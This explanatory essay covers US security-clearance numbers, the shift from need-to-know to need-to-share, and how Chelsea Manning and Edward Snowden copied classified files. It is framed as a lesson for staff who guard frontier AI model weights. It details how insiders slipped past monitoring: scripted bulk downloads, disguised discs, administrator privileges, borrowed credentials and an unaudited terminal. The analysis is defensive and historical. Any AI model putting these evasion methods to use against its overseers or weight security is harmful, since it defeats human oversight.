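# Breadth of cleared access and the Manning, Snowden and Teixeira leaks: what they suggest for staff who run frontier AI models

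## Who is cleared to read classified intelligence, and why are there so many?

A security clearance is an official finding that the United States government may trust a person with classified information up to a stated level. About 4.2 million people held one in October 2019. Three junior people with clearances made some of the largest disclosures of American intelligence on record: Chelsea Manning, an army private, in 2010; Edward Snowden, a contractor, in 2012–2013; and Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Air National Guard, in 2022–2023. These cases raise the question of whether a secret that very many people can reach will eventually be disclosed by a junior one. Companies that build the most capable AI models have reason to ask the same about their models' weights, the numbers a model learned in training, because anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Copies of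 the weights are stored on the inference fleet, the servers that answer users' requests, often at many sites. The operations staff who keep those servers, networks and buildings running include contractors and cloud providers' employees. It is not at all obvious that what is true of documents is also true of weights, and much depends on what clearances did and did not control.

### What stands between a person and a document

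The Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023) defines a security clearance as a finding of eligibility, which does not by itself give anyone access to classified material. An official must also brief the person and admit them to classified information, at which point government statisticians move them from "eligible" to "in access". Access also requires a need to know, meaning an official duty that requires the particular information.

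Getting the clearance is the slow part of gaining access to classified intelligence. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the stages in *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025). An agency opens the case, investigators look into the applicant's past, and an adjudicator decides whether to grant the clearance. Under reforms that began in 2018, automated checks of public and government records continue for as long as the person remains cleared, replacing the investigations that used to be repeated every few years. One Defense Department agency conducts about 95 percent of the investigations.

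Intelligence agencies deny few applicants at the adjudication stage. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees these agencies, gave denial rates for seven of them in its *2014 Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2015). The National Security Agency had the highest rate, at 9.2 percent. The CIA denied 6.5 percent and the FBI 0.1 percent, although the FBI rejects some unsuitable applicants in an earlier hiring review that these statistics exclude. When a case took more than a year, the most common reason was foreign influence, followed by financial concerns. Investigators were sensibly looking for people whom a foreign service might recruit or whose debts might tempt them, but this is a poor test of whether a 22-year-old will later decide to publish what he reads.

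Need to know is supposed to limit which information a cleared person can see. Executive Order 12968, which President Bill Clinton signed in 1995, separates it from "need for access", a broader finding that an employee's work requires material at a given level, such as Secret. Need to know concerns specific information, and the order leaves the judgement to an "authorized holder", someone who already has that information. According to a booklet on the secrecy agreement that cleared people sign (the website The Black Vault keeps a copy), the holder must confirm the other person's identity, clearance and need to know.

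The need-to-know rule assumes that one person asks for information and another decides whether to share it. If a supply officer wants a report on an adversary's missile stocks, he asks the analyst who has it, and the analyst agrees or refuses based on some idea of what supply officers do. If the analyst instead posts the report on a web page behind a login, he decides once for everyone who will ever log in. After that, nobody asks readers why they want the report, even though the definition of need to know hasn't changed.

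Classification levels don't limit readers to particular subjects, because they grade documents by the harm that disclosure could cause. Under the White House's 1982 classification order, since replaced, Confidential was for information whose disclosure could cause "damage" to national security, and Secret was for information whose disclosure could cause "serious damage". Top Secret, then and now, is for exceptionally grave damage. Sensitive Compartmented Information is intelligence under extra restrictions, and a person with a Top Secret clearance needs separate approval to read it. The combination is abbreviated TS-SCI. A Secret clearance therefore covers Secret documents on any subject from any agency, provided the reader needs them for work, and if nobody checks that need, the level is the only remaining restriction.

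### How many people

For decades there was no official total of security clearances. Congress ordered an annual count in the Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal year 2010, and the first one put the number at more than 4.2 million in 2010, which turned out to be an undercount. The Federation of American Scientists (2012) recalled that the figure astonished observers because earlier estimates had been more than a million lower.

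A year later ODNI revised the 2010 figure to 4.7 million and reported 4.86 million for October 2011. Its *Report on Security Clearance Determinations* for 2011 attributes most of the apparent growth to a change of method. ODNI had begun to count everyone the Defense Department had found eligible, including people not yet briefed. The department determines eligibility in advance so that it can quickly fill posts that require access to classified material. People in this reserve can start reading such material after a briefing, with no further investigation.

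ODNI's *2013 Report on Security Clearance Determinations* was the first edition to separate people who had access to classified information from those who were only eligible for it. In October 2012, 4.92 million people were eligible, and 3.12 million of them had access. The number eligible peaked at 5.15 million in October 2013. In a 2014 review, the White House budget office called the continuing growth problematic, partly because of its cost, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Rises to 5.1 Million* (2014).

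The total fell for four years after its 2013 peak, to 4.03 million in October 2017, according to ODNI's *2015 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* and *Fiscal Year 2017 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations*. ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020), the last public edition, shows the number rising again. The table gives the figures in millions of people as of 1 October each year. The Top Secret and contractor columns count everyone eligible for access, whether or not they have it.

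| Year | Eligible | In access | Top Secret | Contractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 4.86 | – | 1.41 | 1.08 |
| 2012 | 4.92 | 3.12 | 1.41 | 1.07 |
| 2013 | 5.15 | 3.09 | 1.53 | 1.06 |
| 2014 | 4.51 | 2.93 | 1.41 | 0.94 |
| 2015 | 4.25 | 2.87 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| 2016 | 4.08 | 2.84 | 1.33 | – |
| 2017 | 4.03 | 2.83 | 1.31 | – |
| 2018 | 4.07 | 2.87 | 1.33 | 0.95 |
| 2019 | 4.24 | 2.95 | 1.38 | 1.03 |

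(A dash means that the report behind that row gives no such figure.)

The eligible total in the first column fell by 1.12 million between October 2013 and October 2017, but about 860,000 of those people had no access to begin with, so the fall after Snowden's leaks mostly did not cut people off from secrets. Much of it was bookkeeping. In fiscal 2014, according to ODNI, a single clean-up of the Defense Department's database removed roughly 440,000 records of people with no responsible security office who had shown no activity, or received no briefing, for two years. Another routine closed the access of people who had left the military or died. The Director of National Intelligence did order agencies in October 2013 to review who still needed eligibility, but that review accounted for a cut of 3.1 percent in a year when the total fell by 12.3 percent.

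The number of people with access to Top Secret information is more relevant to intelligence leaks, and it changed little. It was 1.20 million in October 2012, the year before Snowden's disclosures, and 1.28 million a year later. It fell to 1.19 million in 2017, but by October 2019, the latest count, it had risen to 1.25 million, which is more than in 2012.

Contractors are especially relevant to AI companies, whose operations staff often work for other firms. In October 2019, contractors made up about 24 percent of everyone eligible for access to classified information but 36 percent of those eligible for Top Secret. The true shares are probably somewhat higher, because ODNI counts another 316,000 people as "other", a category that mixes government and contractor personnel whose records do not show who employs them.

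No edition of the annual report after fiscal 2019 appears to be public. The 2019 edition came out only because the Federation of American Scientists filed a freedom-of-information request, according to *How many people have a security clearance* (2021), from the recruitment site ClearanceJobs. The site's *How many people have a top secret security clearance* (2022) still listed 2019 as the last reported year in August 2022. As of January 2024, the law still required the President to send Congress a count by 1 February every year, according to the text on FindLaw.

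The public record does not show whether the cleared population has grown since 2019. GAO gives one newer figure, a "national security population" of about 5.4 million on 1 October 2022, of whom about 5 million belonged to the Defense Department or its contractors. That total includes people eligible for sensitive posts but not for classified information, so comparing it with the 4.24 million of 2019 would overstate any growth by an unknown amount. GAO also checked 305 statistics, including some counts of cleared people, that ODNI used to oversee clearances at seven agencies in the third quarter of fiscal 2024. It found 63 percent inaccurate or incomplete. The sample does not represent the whole government, but the seven agencies together report on more than 90 percent of the people in question.

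When CNN ran a story in 2022 promising that the number of Top Secret clearances would shock its readers, ClearanceJobs replied that the surprise might be how few such people are at work. The site has a commercial interest in the market for cleared workers, but it has a point. A large army with bases around the world, and the agencies and firms that support it, need a great many people who can read an operations order. The total number of clearances also does not measure how many people could open any one document. If every file had gone only to the forty people who worked on its subject, 4 million clearances would have meant a large administrative expense but little exposure. The exposure came from a policy of sharing and a network that made sharing the default.

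### From "need to know" to "need to share"

The policy came out of the attacks of 11 September 2001. The 9/11 Commission, which Congress and the President set up to investigate them, concluded in 2004 that agencies had held on to intelligence that others could have used. It put much of the blame on incentives, since officials faced no punishment for keeping reports to themselves and nobody had to bear the long-term consequences of classifying too much. The commission wanted agencies to replace their "need-to-know" culture of protection with a "need-to-share" culture of integration. It also found that agencies behaved as if they owned the intelligence they collected, and said they should instead feel they have "a duty to the information", as quoted by the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation.

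The commission called for a networked system for sharing information across departments. It also proposed that whoever writes a report separate its content from the sources and methods behind it when writing it, so that many people could read the facts while only a few could see how the government had learned them. This second proposal gets less attention than the slogan, but it shows that the commissioners did not take sharing to mean that everybody should see everything.

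Within months, Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which created the post of Director of National Intelligence, gave the National Counterterrorism Center a basis in law, and required agencies to share information about terrorism. Senators Joseph Lieberman and Susan Collins, who wrote the act, held a hearing on 10 March 2011 about the harm this sharing had done, after WikiLeaks had begun to publish military reports and diplomatic cables. According to the hearing record, *Information Sharing in the Era of WikiLeaks* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2012), Collins said that the goal of the 2004 act still stood and that, to detect and stop terrorists, "the 'need to share' must replace the 'need to know.'"

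Collins had recent cases in mind that favoured more sharing, though the line sounds reckless out of context. On Christmas Day 2009 a man boarded an airliner with a bomb. An American embassy in Africa had received credible information about him, but it did not reach the counterterrorism centre in time to put him on the no-fly list. The same year, an army major killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas. An FBI-led task force had known about his messages to a terrorist suspect but had not told the army. Collins also cited a plot against the New York subway that agencies had stopped by sharing what they knew. Lieberman warned against a sweeping response to a problem that called for a precise one.

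In the same statement, Collins asked for role-based access, in which people would see material that fits their position and need a supervisor's approval for anything further. This is a form of need to know, enforced by software and a supervisor instead of the colleague who used to hold the file. She blamed the leak on an "astonishing lack of management and technical controls." So two of the people most responsible for the sharing policy thought agencies could share widely and still limit each reader to what his job required. Critics of sharing, as Lieberman summarised them, replied that most of the leaked material would have been out of reach if it had not been on a shared system. Both views can be true if the government could have built a shared system with those limits but did not.

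### SIPRNet and JWICS

The Defense Department uses SIPRNet, the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network, for information classified up to Secret. Takai and Ferguson (2011), the department's chief information officer and its second-ranking intelligence official, give the fullest public description of its design in *Joint Statement for the Record*. The department created the network in the mid-1990s, before the 9/11 Commission, to carry plans, orders and intelligence between commanders and units in the field. By 2011 it connected about 2,000 Defense Department locations and had between 400,000 and 500,000 users in the department. The network kept outsiders out by requiring every user to have a Secret clearance and by protecting every connection physically and with encryption that separated it from other networks.

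SIPRNet worked much like the public internet. Each base, command or agency ran its own local network and chose what to share with the rest. Most of the material was on web pages, and a user who searched for a subject got links to whatever any connected department had on it, provided that department's site let him in. Thomas Ferguson, who testified alongside Teresa Takai, told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that the network carried financial and personnel data as well as operations and intelligence. Passwords protected much of that material, but anyone on the network could open whatever had none.

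So much data was left open partly because restricting it took clerical work. According to Takai and Ferguson, the sites that did restrict access mostly relied on passwords, and someone had to issue and manage thousands of them and decide who should have each one. They counted the large amount of data with "little or no access controls" among the major contributing factors in the leak to WikiLeaks.

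Everybody involved could also reasonably think that enforcing need to know was someone else's job. The State Department had put a selection of its cables on SIPRNet at the request of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and the Defense Department had paid for it. The State Department's under secretary for management, Patrick Kennedy, told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that his department could not sensibly decide which private or lieutenant in each of 65 agencies should see which cable. The agency that received the material was responsible for controlling its own people's access. Within the receiving agencies, Ferguson explained, the owner of each site decided who could enter it. In the war zones, commanders wanted speed and accepted the risk of looser controls because, as Ferguson recounted their reasoning, "these people are cleared".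 The State Department was relying on the recipient, the recipient on the site owner, and the site owner on a background investigation that did not cover what the reader needed to see.

When Collins asked how a private could have had such broad access, Ferguson answered that the department grants access by mission, not rank. An intelligence analyst supporting troops in combat needs intelligence whatever his age or pay. Junior staff therefore tend to have broad access. Armies and their contractors give young, junior staff a large share of routine analysis, message handling and computer maintenance, and all of that work exposes them to a great deal of material.

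Better access controls would have had limited effect. The Defense Department was already planning smart cards that would identify each user and eventually tie what he could open to his role. Takai and Ferguson supported the plan but acknowledged its limits. Someone would have to sort a vast workforce into roles and decide what each role should see. The software could keep a financial analyst away from bulk intelligence, but a general intelligence analyst or an operational planner, they wrote, would still need "enormous amounts of data" to do the job. A need-to-know rule could not have narrowed these people's access much without also limiting the work they could do.

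The counterpart for more sensitive material is JWICS, the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, which carries Top Secret and compartmented intelligence. Takai and Ferguson gave no count of its users, but they need Top Secret clearance, and 1.25 million people were in access at that level in October 2019. The number with JWICS accounts must be smaller, because many of those people lack admission to compartmented information or have no terminal. Officials evidently regarded JWICS as safer than SIPRNet. Kennedy told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that the State Department continued to distribute cables over JWICS after it cut off SIPRNet's access to its cable database in late 2010. Compartments limit what a JWICS user may read only if someone has put a document into one and keeps the list of admitted people short. For everything else on the network,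 there is still the question of who checks that users need to know what they read.

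## How did Manning copy a quarter of a million diplomatic cables?

Chelsea Manning, then known as Bradley, arrived at Forward Operating Base Hammer, on the eastern side of Baghdad, on 11 October 2009. She was in her early twenties and worked in the intelligence section of an army brigade. Between February and April 2010 she sent hundreds of thousands of military reports and diplomatic cables to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents. She copied them from SIPRNet with an ordinary analyst's account and carried them out of a secure workroom on compact discs.

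### What the job needed

Much of Manning's work used "significant activity" reports, the short records that units file after a bombing, firefight or similar event. Her job included downloading these reports, indexing them and plotting them on maps, according to the Army appeal court's summary of the evidence in FindLaw's *United States v. Manning*. US Central Command kept the reports in two databases, one for Iraq and one for Afghanistan. In *Statement in Support of Providence Inquiry*, which she gave to the court-martial in support of her guilty pleas to some of the charges, Manning (2013) said the databases held millions of records and that thousands of soldiers, civilians and contractors used them. She described her own access to both as "unlimited".

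The brigade covered eastern Baghdad, so its analysts needed the Iraqi reports, including some from other parts of the country, to recognise patterns of attacks. Their access to the Afghan reports is harder to justify. The army had first planned to send the brigade to Afghanistan, and Manning had worked with Afghan reports while it trained in New York State. She switched to Iraqi reports when the destination changed, but she could still open the Afghan ones.

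A supervisor would have had trouble telling whether Manning was snooping or doing her job diligently. She was an "all-source" analyst, meaning she combined every kind of intelligence, and she said the job required her to look "anywhere and everywhere". The appeal court described her as an excellent analyst for her rank and experience. She also knew the rules. She had signed two nondisclosure agreements, and in 2008 she made a slide show that warned against posting classified information on the internet.

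### How the cables reached Baghdad

A diplomatic cable is a formal message between Washington and an embassy. Cables contain candid assessments of conditions abroad, and some help the armed forces plan operations, according to *Statement of Ambassador Patrick Kennedy* (Kennedy, 2011). After the attacks of September 2001, the Defense Department led a programme to share this reporting more widely. Charlie Wisecarver, the State Department's former chief technology officer, testified at Manning's trial that the programme began in 2003 as Horizontal Fusion and became the Net-Centric Diplomacy database in 2006. He said the database was to supply "information for the war fighter", Courthouse News reported.

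The embassy employee who prepared a cable added codes that determined where the State Department's computers sent it. If one of the codes was SIPDIS, short for SIPRNet distribution, a copy went into Net-Centric Diplomacy, where anyone who could get on SIPRNet could read it. Wisecarver testified that no further restriction applied, according to *Content, access, and value of the State Department cables* (Fuller, 2013), a courtroom report for Manning's support network.

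The State Department did have stricter codes, such as NODIS for the most sensitive messages, and a cable with a code that limited its distribution was not supposed to carry SIPDIS. Embassy staff could use SIPDIS to share a cable with everyone on SIPRNet or omit it to keep the cable out of the database, but they could not use it to send a cable only to people who worked on Iraq. Warrick (2010), in *WikiLeaks cable dump reveals flaws of State Department's information-sharing tool*, quoted an unnamed department official who said that embassy employees added SIPDIS by rote, often without fully understanding it.

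The State Department was more careful on its own systems. Kennedy told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that staff on the French desk and staff on the Japan desk received different material. Warrick reported that the department had also made it difficult to copy classified files onto discs or flash drives. Neither safeguard applied to the cables on SIPRNet, where the department left the receiving agencies to control access.

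Manning learned about the database from the head of her section, Captain Steven Lim, who emailed his analysts a link and, by her account, told them to read the cables and use them in their work. She dated the email to late December 2009, but a summary of Lim's expected testimony, reproduced in O'Brien's *US v Pfc. Manning, Captain Steven Lim*, dates it to early January.

Manning read almost every cable about Iraq and then searched for whatever interested her. People in a WikiLeaks chat room had been discussing Iceland's dispute with Britain and the Netherlands over its failed banks, so she looked for cables about it and, on 14 February 2010, found one. It was in the same database as the cables about Iraq and opened in the same way, although it had no bearing on the security of eastern Baghdad.

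In May 2010 the Director of National Intelligence, Dennis Blair, asked Secretary of State Hillary Clinton to expand the database to include emails between State Department officials. According to Warrick, Clinton refused.

### Out of the building on compact discs

Prosecutors accused Manning of releasing more than 700,000 files, according to NDTV. The table lists the main disclosures. The dates she sent them are from her statement, although the appeal court puts the first upload in January.

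| Material | Sent to WikiLeaks | Published |
|---|---|---|
| War reports from Iraq and Afghanistan, 2004–2009 | 3 February 2010 | Afghan reports in July 2010, Iraqi reports in October 2010 |
| One cable about Iceland | 15 February 2010 | Within hours |
| Video of a 2007 helicopter attack in Baghdad | About 21 February 2010 | 5 April 2010 |
| About 700 assessments of Guantánamo detainees | 8 March 2010 | April 2011 |
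| About 250,000 cables | About 10 April 2010 | From November 2010 |

She also sent several smaller sets of documents, including the files of an army investigation into an airstrike that reportedly killed 100 or more Afghan civilians.

Manning first copied the war reports as a backup, because the computers in the workroom crashed often and her training had taught her to keep copies. Another analyst, Chad Madaras, used the same machine on the day shift while she worked nights. He testified that technicians had to wipe it repeatedly and that analysts were expected to save their files to discs or a shared drive, according to CounterPunch's *The Programs Manning Used Weren't Prohibited* (2013). At first Manning saved only reports from the brigade's own area. Later she decided it would be easier to save everything and spent about a week on each country's reports, exporting a month of data at a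 time while she did other work. She labelled the discs and left them in the open for the rest of the section to use.

On 8 January 2010 Manning put a disc of war reports in her uniform pocket at the end of a shift, copied it onto her own laptop in her quarters and returned it at the start of her next shift. She then took the data home on leave. By her account, she offered it to the *Washington Post*, where a reporter did not seem to take her seriously, and left a message at the *New York Times* that nobody answered. After that, she sent it to WikiLeaks.

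Manning copied the cables between 28 March and 9 April using Wget, a free program that downloads files automatically, which she left running in the background while she worked. She copied about 250,000 cables in those 13 days. Reading them at one a minute, without sleep, would have taken nearly six months. David Shaver, an Army forensic analyst, counted more than 149,000 connections to the server in a single day. Courthouse News reported that when the judge asked whether a person could do that without software, Shaver said a really dedicated one might, but would be clicking a lot.

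The appeal court wrote that the larger file of cables was corrupted and that Manning could not upload all of it. Manning said the corrupted file was a later update, which she downloaded on 3 May. Her version fits better, because WikiLeaks did obtain the 250,000 cables.

There was little evidence that all this was hacking, as prosecutors described it. A State Department manager who had examined the firewall logs testified that he found no sign that Manning had used any tool to get past the firewall. She did, however, ask WikiLeaks' founder, Julian Assange, to help her browse SIPRNet anonymously, according to the appeal court.

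The network let Manning open any cable in the database, but the appeal court still upheld her conviction for exceeding her authorised access, because Wget fetched the cables straight from the server and bypassed the web portal. The judges wrote that the case would "present a different issue" if she had clicked through the portal for each of the 75 or so cables that this charge covered. Shaver had testified that nobody had specifically approved Wget for army computers but that it wasn't prohibited either. But the court pointed to the agreement Manning had signed, which banned unauthorised software.

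In court, Manning described the discs as labelled backups. In an online chat in May 2010, she had described bringing in a disc marked as music, erasing the songs and writing the files over them. The two accounts may refer to different occasions, and in both the discs attracted no attention. According to the summary of Lim's expected testimony, soldiers could bring music discs into the secure room, and the section had never written a standard operating procedure for this.

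### What the Defense Department found

In August 2010, soon after WikiLeaks published the Afghan reports, the Secretary of Defense ordered two internal studies. The department's intelligence chief led a review of its information-security policy, and the Joint Staff examined how units in forward areas handled classified material. Takai and Ferguson told Congress that the studies had found these units relied too much on removable media. The studies also found that the department had little ability to notice abnormal behaviour on its classified networks. It needed a better process for reporting security incidents and a clearer definition of who was responsible for detecting and dealing with insiders, people who misuse access they were properly granted.

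Commanders had reasons for allowing the discs. Troops in Iraq had to move information quickly from SIPRNet to other networks, including those of allied forces, and discs were a fast way to do it. Thomas Ferguson told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that many agencies in the United States had blocked such copying for a decade or more. In Iraq the department had already disabled thumb drives but had left the disc drives working. (It restricted those after the leak.)

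In 2008 the department also began to install the Host Based Security System, software that can stop a computer from writing to a disc and report every attempt. Ferguson said that about 40 percent of the department's systems in the United States had it by the time Manning was copying files, but that it was not available in Iraq. Many of the computers there were "cobbled together" from different systems, and technicians would have had to adapt the software to each kind. He added that the department had worried mostly about outside intruders. The software might not have stopped Manning, because commanders in Iraq wanted their analysts to be able to write discs, but it would have reported what she was doing.

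Susan Collins, the committee's senior Republican, doubted that the problem was so hard. She said her credit card company could spot an unusual charge almost at once, while the military had missed more than a quarter of a million downloads. A law that she and Joseph Lieberman wrote in 2007 already required agencies to install some means of auditing their classified systems. The firewall logs and Shaver's count of connections support her view, since they show that the copying left clear traces, which investigators used afterwards but nobody noticed at the time.

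Narrower access would have protected some of the material. If the database had limited analysts to cables about their own region, Manning could not have opened most of the cables she took. A similar rule could have kept her from opening the Afghan war reports. It would have protected almost none of the Iraq war reports, of which WikiLeaks published about 400,000, because her job was to study them. Only limits on copying, or monitoring for it, could have stopped her from taking those.

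Closer supervision might have helped too. Collins cited press reports that Manning had mental health problems, had assaulted colleagues and had gone to Iraq although supervisors advised against it. Lim was expected to testify that he had reprimanded a sergeant for not telling him about Manning's difficulties. Ferguson, who would not discuss Manning's case in detail, said the department had not trained supervisors well enough to recognise such signs. He added that some supervisors were afraid to act because a problem soldier might reflect badly on them.

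### How the Army found out

WikiLeaks published the helicopter video on 5 April 2010, while Manning was still at work. One of Manning's supervisors said she thought it was fake. By Manning's account, Manning emailed her the published version and a link to the copy on the section's shared drive, so the supervisor could compare them. The Army removed Manning from the secure room on 8 May, but that was because of an altercation.

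The government learned about the leak because Manning described it to Adrian Lamo, a computer hacker, in an online conversation that began on 20 May. Lamo reported her to law enforcement on 25 May, and about five days later the Army put her in pretrial confinement, while most of the material was still unpublished.

In 2013 a military judge convicted Manning of offences including six Espionage Act counts and sentenced her to 35 years in prison. On 17 January 2017 President Barack Obama commuted her sentence to time served plus 120 days, which left the conviction in place. The Army appeal court affirmed the conviction in May 2018 and found that she had no First Amendment right to make the disclosures, according to the Knight Institute's *Military Appellate Ct. Op., United States v. Manning* (2018).

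### How much harm the leak did

Takai and Ferguson told Congress in 2011 that the disclosures had damaged national security and endangered people who had tried to cooperate with the United States. They gave no examples and said the full effect might not be evident for some time. Kennedy testified that some foreign governments had become less willing to share information, and he told Warrick that trust built over many years had "ruptured now, all over the world". When Lieberman traveled, foreign leaders told him, half-jokingly, that they hoped their conversation would not appear on WikiLeaks.

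Manning argued that the war reports lost most of their sensitivity within two or three days, once the unit had moved on or the press had covered the event. She told WikiLeaks that the files contained nothing that would identify sources, and she hoped they would start a public debate about the wars. She said the cables were the only documents she was not "absolutely certain" were harmless. She eventually decided they might embarrass the United States but would not damage it, because most were unclassified and all carried the SIPDIS code.

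Her lawyers also argued at trial that at least a million government employees could already read the cables. Wisecarver could not confirm the figure. The defence also disputed the records' value, because the maximum sentence for stealing government property rises from one year to ten if the property is worth more than $1,000. A counterintelligence expert had testified about what foreign buyers might pay for some of the records, and her appeal lawyers called his method unreliable in *Manning Filed Brief*. This dispute was about the records' price rather than the harm from publishing them, and a foreign intelligence service might pay well for a document whose publication hurts nobody.

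Manning probably put too much trust in the SIPDIS code. If embassy staff added it by rote, the code is weak evidence that anyone had judged a cable's contents safe to share widely. The official who described this habit to Warrick cited a cable with embarrassing remarks about Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, and wondered why a soldier would need to see it.

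## How did Snowden take files his job did not require?

In 2012 and 2013, Edward Snowden, then 29, copied a very large number of files from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. For most of this period, his job was to keep computers working and move files between them, so he had little official reason to read the files, whereas Manning's job had required her to read widely.

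The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) is the fullest official account, and it is hostile to Snowden. To avoid disturbing a possible prosecution, the Committee's staff did not interview him, and they learned what his co-workers had said from officials who had read reports of the interviews. The published version also has many redactions. But the rebuttals by Snowden, his lawyer and several journalists mostly concern his character, his motives and the number of documents he took, and deal much less with how he got at the files.

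### A warning that reached only the CIA

Snowden first obtained a Top Secret clearance in 2005, for a job at the reception desk of a university research centre. He then worked for a CIA contractor, and in August 2006 he joined the CIA in a post the Committee described as entry-level, installing and maintaining communications systems. The agency sent him to Geneva the following year. His supervisor there recorded six counselling sessions about his behaviour between October 2007 and April 2008. In September 2008 he asked to end his posting early, and when his managers refused, he travelled to Washington anyway for medical appointments.

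In early 2009 Snowden applied for a job with Perot Systems, an NSA contractor that Dell bought later that year. On 31 March, NSA looked him up in Scattered Castles, the database intelligence agencies use to check one another's clearances. NSA found nothing against him and approved his access a week later. About three weeks after the check, an entry that would have interested NSA was added to his record, but the agency did not learn of it. The published review omits the entry's contents but notes that the database's alert function for such entries has since been fixed. The Committee could not tell whether NSA would have treated him differently if it had known about the entry.

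In September 2010, Dell tried to move Snowden to a job supporting the CIA's computers, but the CIA did act on the entry and refused him access. Dell put him on leave for three months and then found him a post that needed no clearance. Dell therefore knew about the CIA's refusal when it gave him a job at another intelligence agency early in 2012.

Accounts differ on what had worried the CIA about Snowden. In the *New York Times*, Schmitt cited two senior officials who said the CIA had suspected Snowden of trying to break into classified files and had decided to send him home. A day later, Schmitt's *C.I.A. Disputes Early Suspicions on Snowden* (2013) reported that the agency denied both claims. Techdirt, which had repeated the first story, withdrew it in *CIA Warned About Snowden Trying To Get Into Computers* (2013). According to Time (2013), the CIA had treated the supervisor's report as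 a mild complaint about personal behaviour, so nobody forwarded it automatically. The House review does not settle the matter. It describes repeated quarrels with his managers, but many people have such quarrels without leaking anything.

Snowden's periodic reinvestigation, which the contractor U.S. Information Services completed in May 2011, was a second chance to find the problem, but the investigators reported nothing adverse. After the leak, the government's counterintelligence office reviewed their work and called it incomplete. They had not tried to verify his CIA employment or speak to his supervisors there, and they had accepted his account of a past security violation without checking it. They identified no character references beyond the two he had listed, his mother and his girlfriend.

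### What an administrator could reach

Snowden moved to Hawaii at the end of March 2012 to work for Dell as a systems administrator at an NSA site. He had privileged access, the extra rights that let administrators configure, maintain and inspect computers. Part of his job was to move large numbers of files between the servers that other employees used, but he did not need to use the intelligence on those servers for his work.

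Snowden could read much of what he leaked without privileged access. Two officials told NPR (2013) that the documents had all been in a file-sharing area on NSA's internal website, where analysts read and discussed them. One official said anyone with a TS-SCI clearance could open that area. As on SIPRNet, nobody checked each reader's need to know.

The NSA had also given Snowden the job of going into this area and moving especially sensitive documents somewhere more secure. One of the officials told NPR, "He was observed [moving documents], but it was his job." A clerk or an analyst who opened thousands of unrelated files might have had to explain why, but Snowden was supposed to be handling them.

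According to the House Intelligence Committee, Snowden began with two download programs, one of them Wget, which Manning had also used. Both were on NSA's classified networks for administrators' legitimate use. He gave the programs lists of web addresses, and they copied whatever they found there, from NSA's networks and from other agencies' classified web pages. The Committee noted that he did not aim them at material about privacy or civil liberties. Officials told the *New York Times* that the copying ran while he did his day job (reprinted in The Durango Herald as *Snowden used low-cost tool to best NSA*).

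Next, according to the Committee, he used his administrator's rights to search other employees' personal network drives and copy what interested him. Some of the drives belonged to people who were deciding whether to hire him for another job, and he searched those for files about hiring and promotion. An administrator can have good reasons to open a colleague's drive, such as restoring lost files or freeing up space, but the ability to open it does not depend on the reason.

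He also asked several co-workers for their security credentials, which gave him access to material he could not open with his own. The Committee called these colleagues "unwitting", and one of them later lost his clearance and resigned. A source told Reuters that NSA had questioned "a handful" of employees who had given Snowden their login details and removed them from their assignments, according to WNYC's *Snowden Reportedly Used Others' Login Info To Get Secret Data*. Sharing passwords with IT staff is a common lapse in any office, but at NSA it meant that the limits on one employee's access held only if his colleagues refused to share theirs.

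In late March 2013 Snowden joined Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm, as an analyst at an NSA centre that helps to defend military networks against foreign hackers. The Committee found that this job gave him access to more documents, many of which he later removed. He had started copying files the year before. The Committee's review dates the first mass downloads to 12 July 2012, while Reuters' *NSA delayed anti-leak software at base where Snowden worked* (2013) puts the start in April 2012.

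The two accounts differ on how much his privileges mattered. If the officials NPR cited were right that every leaked document came from an area open to all TS-SCI holders, his privileged access mattered mainly for the cover and tools it gave him. The Committee, which reported three years later and could draw on NSA's forensic work, put more emphasis on the drives and credentials. But it was counting everything he copied, while the officials were describing only what he leaked. Taking away his administrator's rights would have protected his colleagues' drives, but he could still have reached the shared area.

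### Why nothing raised an alarm

General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, said in June 2013 that the system "did not work as it should have". When ABC News asked whether he understood why it had not given a warning, he answered, "No, I don't" (*NSA Chief Keith Alexander*, 2013).

The House Intelligence Committee later found that the NSA had alerts for abnormal network traffic, but Snowden's copying did not trigger any because his duties included transferring large amounts of data between servers. According to the Committee, he was authorized to move the data around the network but not to take it off. An alert that measured volume could not distinguish his copying from authorized transfers, because the two looked the same until he took the data off the network.

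Snowden at first saved what he collected on his own network drive. At some point in 2012, a fellow administrator noticed that the drive held far more than most people's and asked him what he was doing. Snowden described a task that fitted his job. The officials who spoke to the *New York Times* also said that somebody at the agency had briefly challenged him, perhaps on the same occasion. It is hard to blame the colleague much, since Snowden's explanation was plausible and checking it would have meant treating a cleared co-worker as a suspect.

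Cleared workplaces discourage that sort of suspicion. Steven Aftergood, a secrecy specialist at the Federation of American Scientists, said in a *Reuters* report quoted by the *ABA Journal* that colleagues treat people who have passed a background check, and especially a polygraph, as trustworthy insiders. Snowden had passed a polygraph before he moved to Hawaii, after an inconclusive first attempt. Richard Bejtlich, a computer security strategist, told the *New York Times* that most organisations assume anyone already inside is supposed to be there, but that this did not explain why the NSA had missed such excessive activity.

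NSA's auditing also had a gap. The agency logged what people did on ordinary desktop computers, but the Hawaii site was replacing these with terminals connected to central servers, and in the meantime many staff had a hybrid of the two. Snowden asked for a hybrid in August 2012 and needed no special approval, because they were common there. The Committee found that it gave him a loophole in the auditing, but found no evidence that NSA had known of the weakness. When he moved to Booz Allen in 2013, his new desk had no hybrid, so he drove twenty minutes after hours to use his old one. His new job gave him no reason to visit that building, but evidently he could still get in and use the computer.

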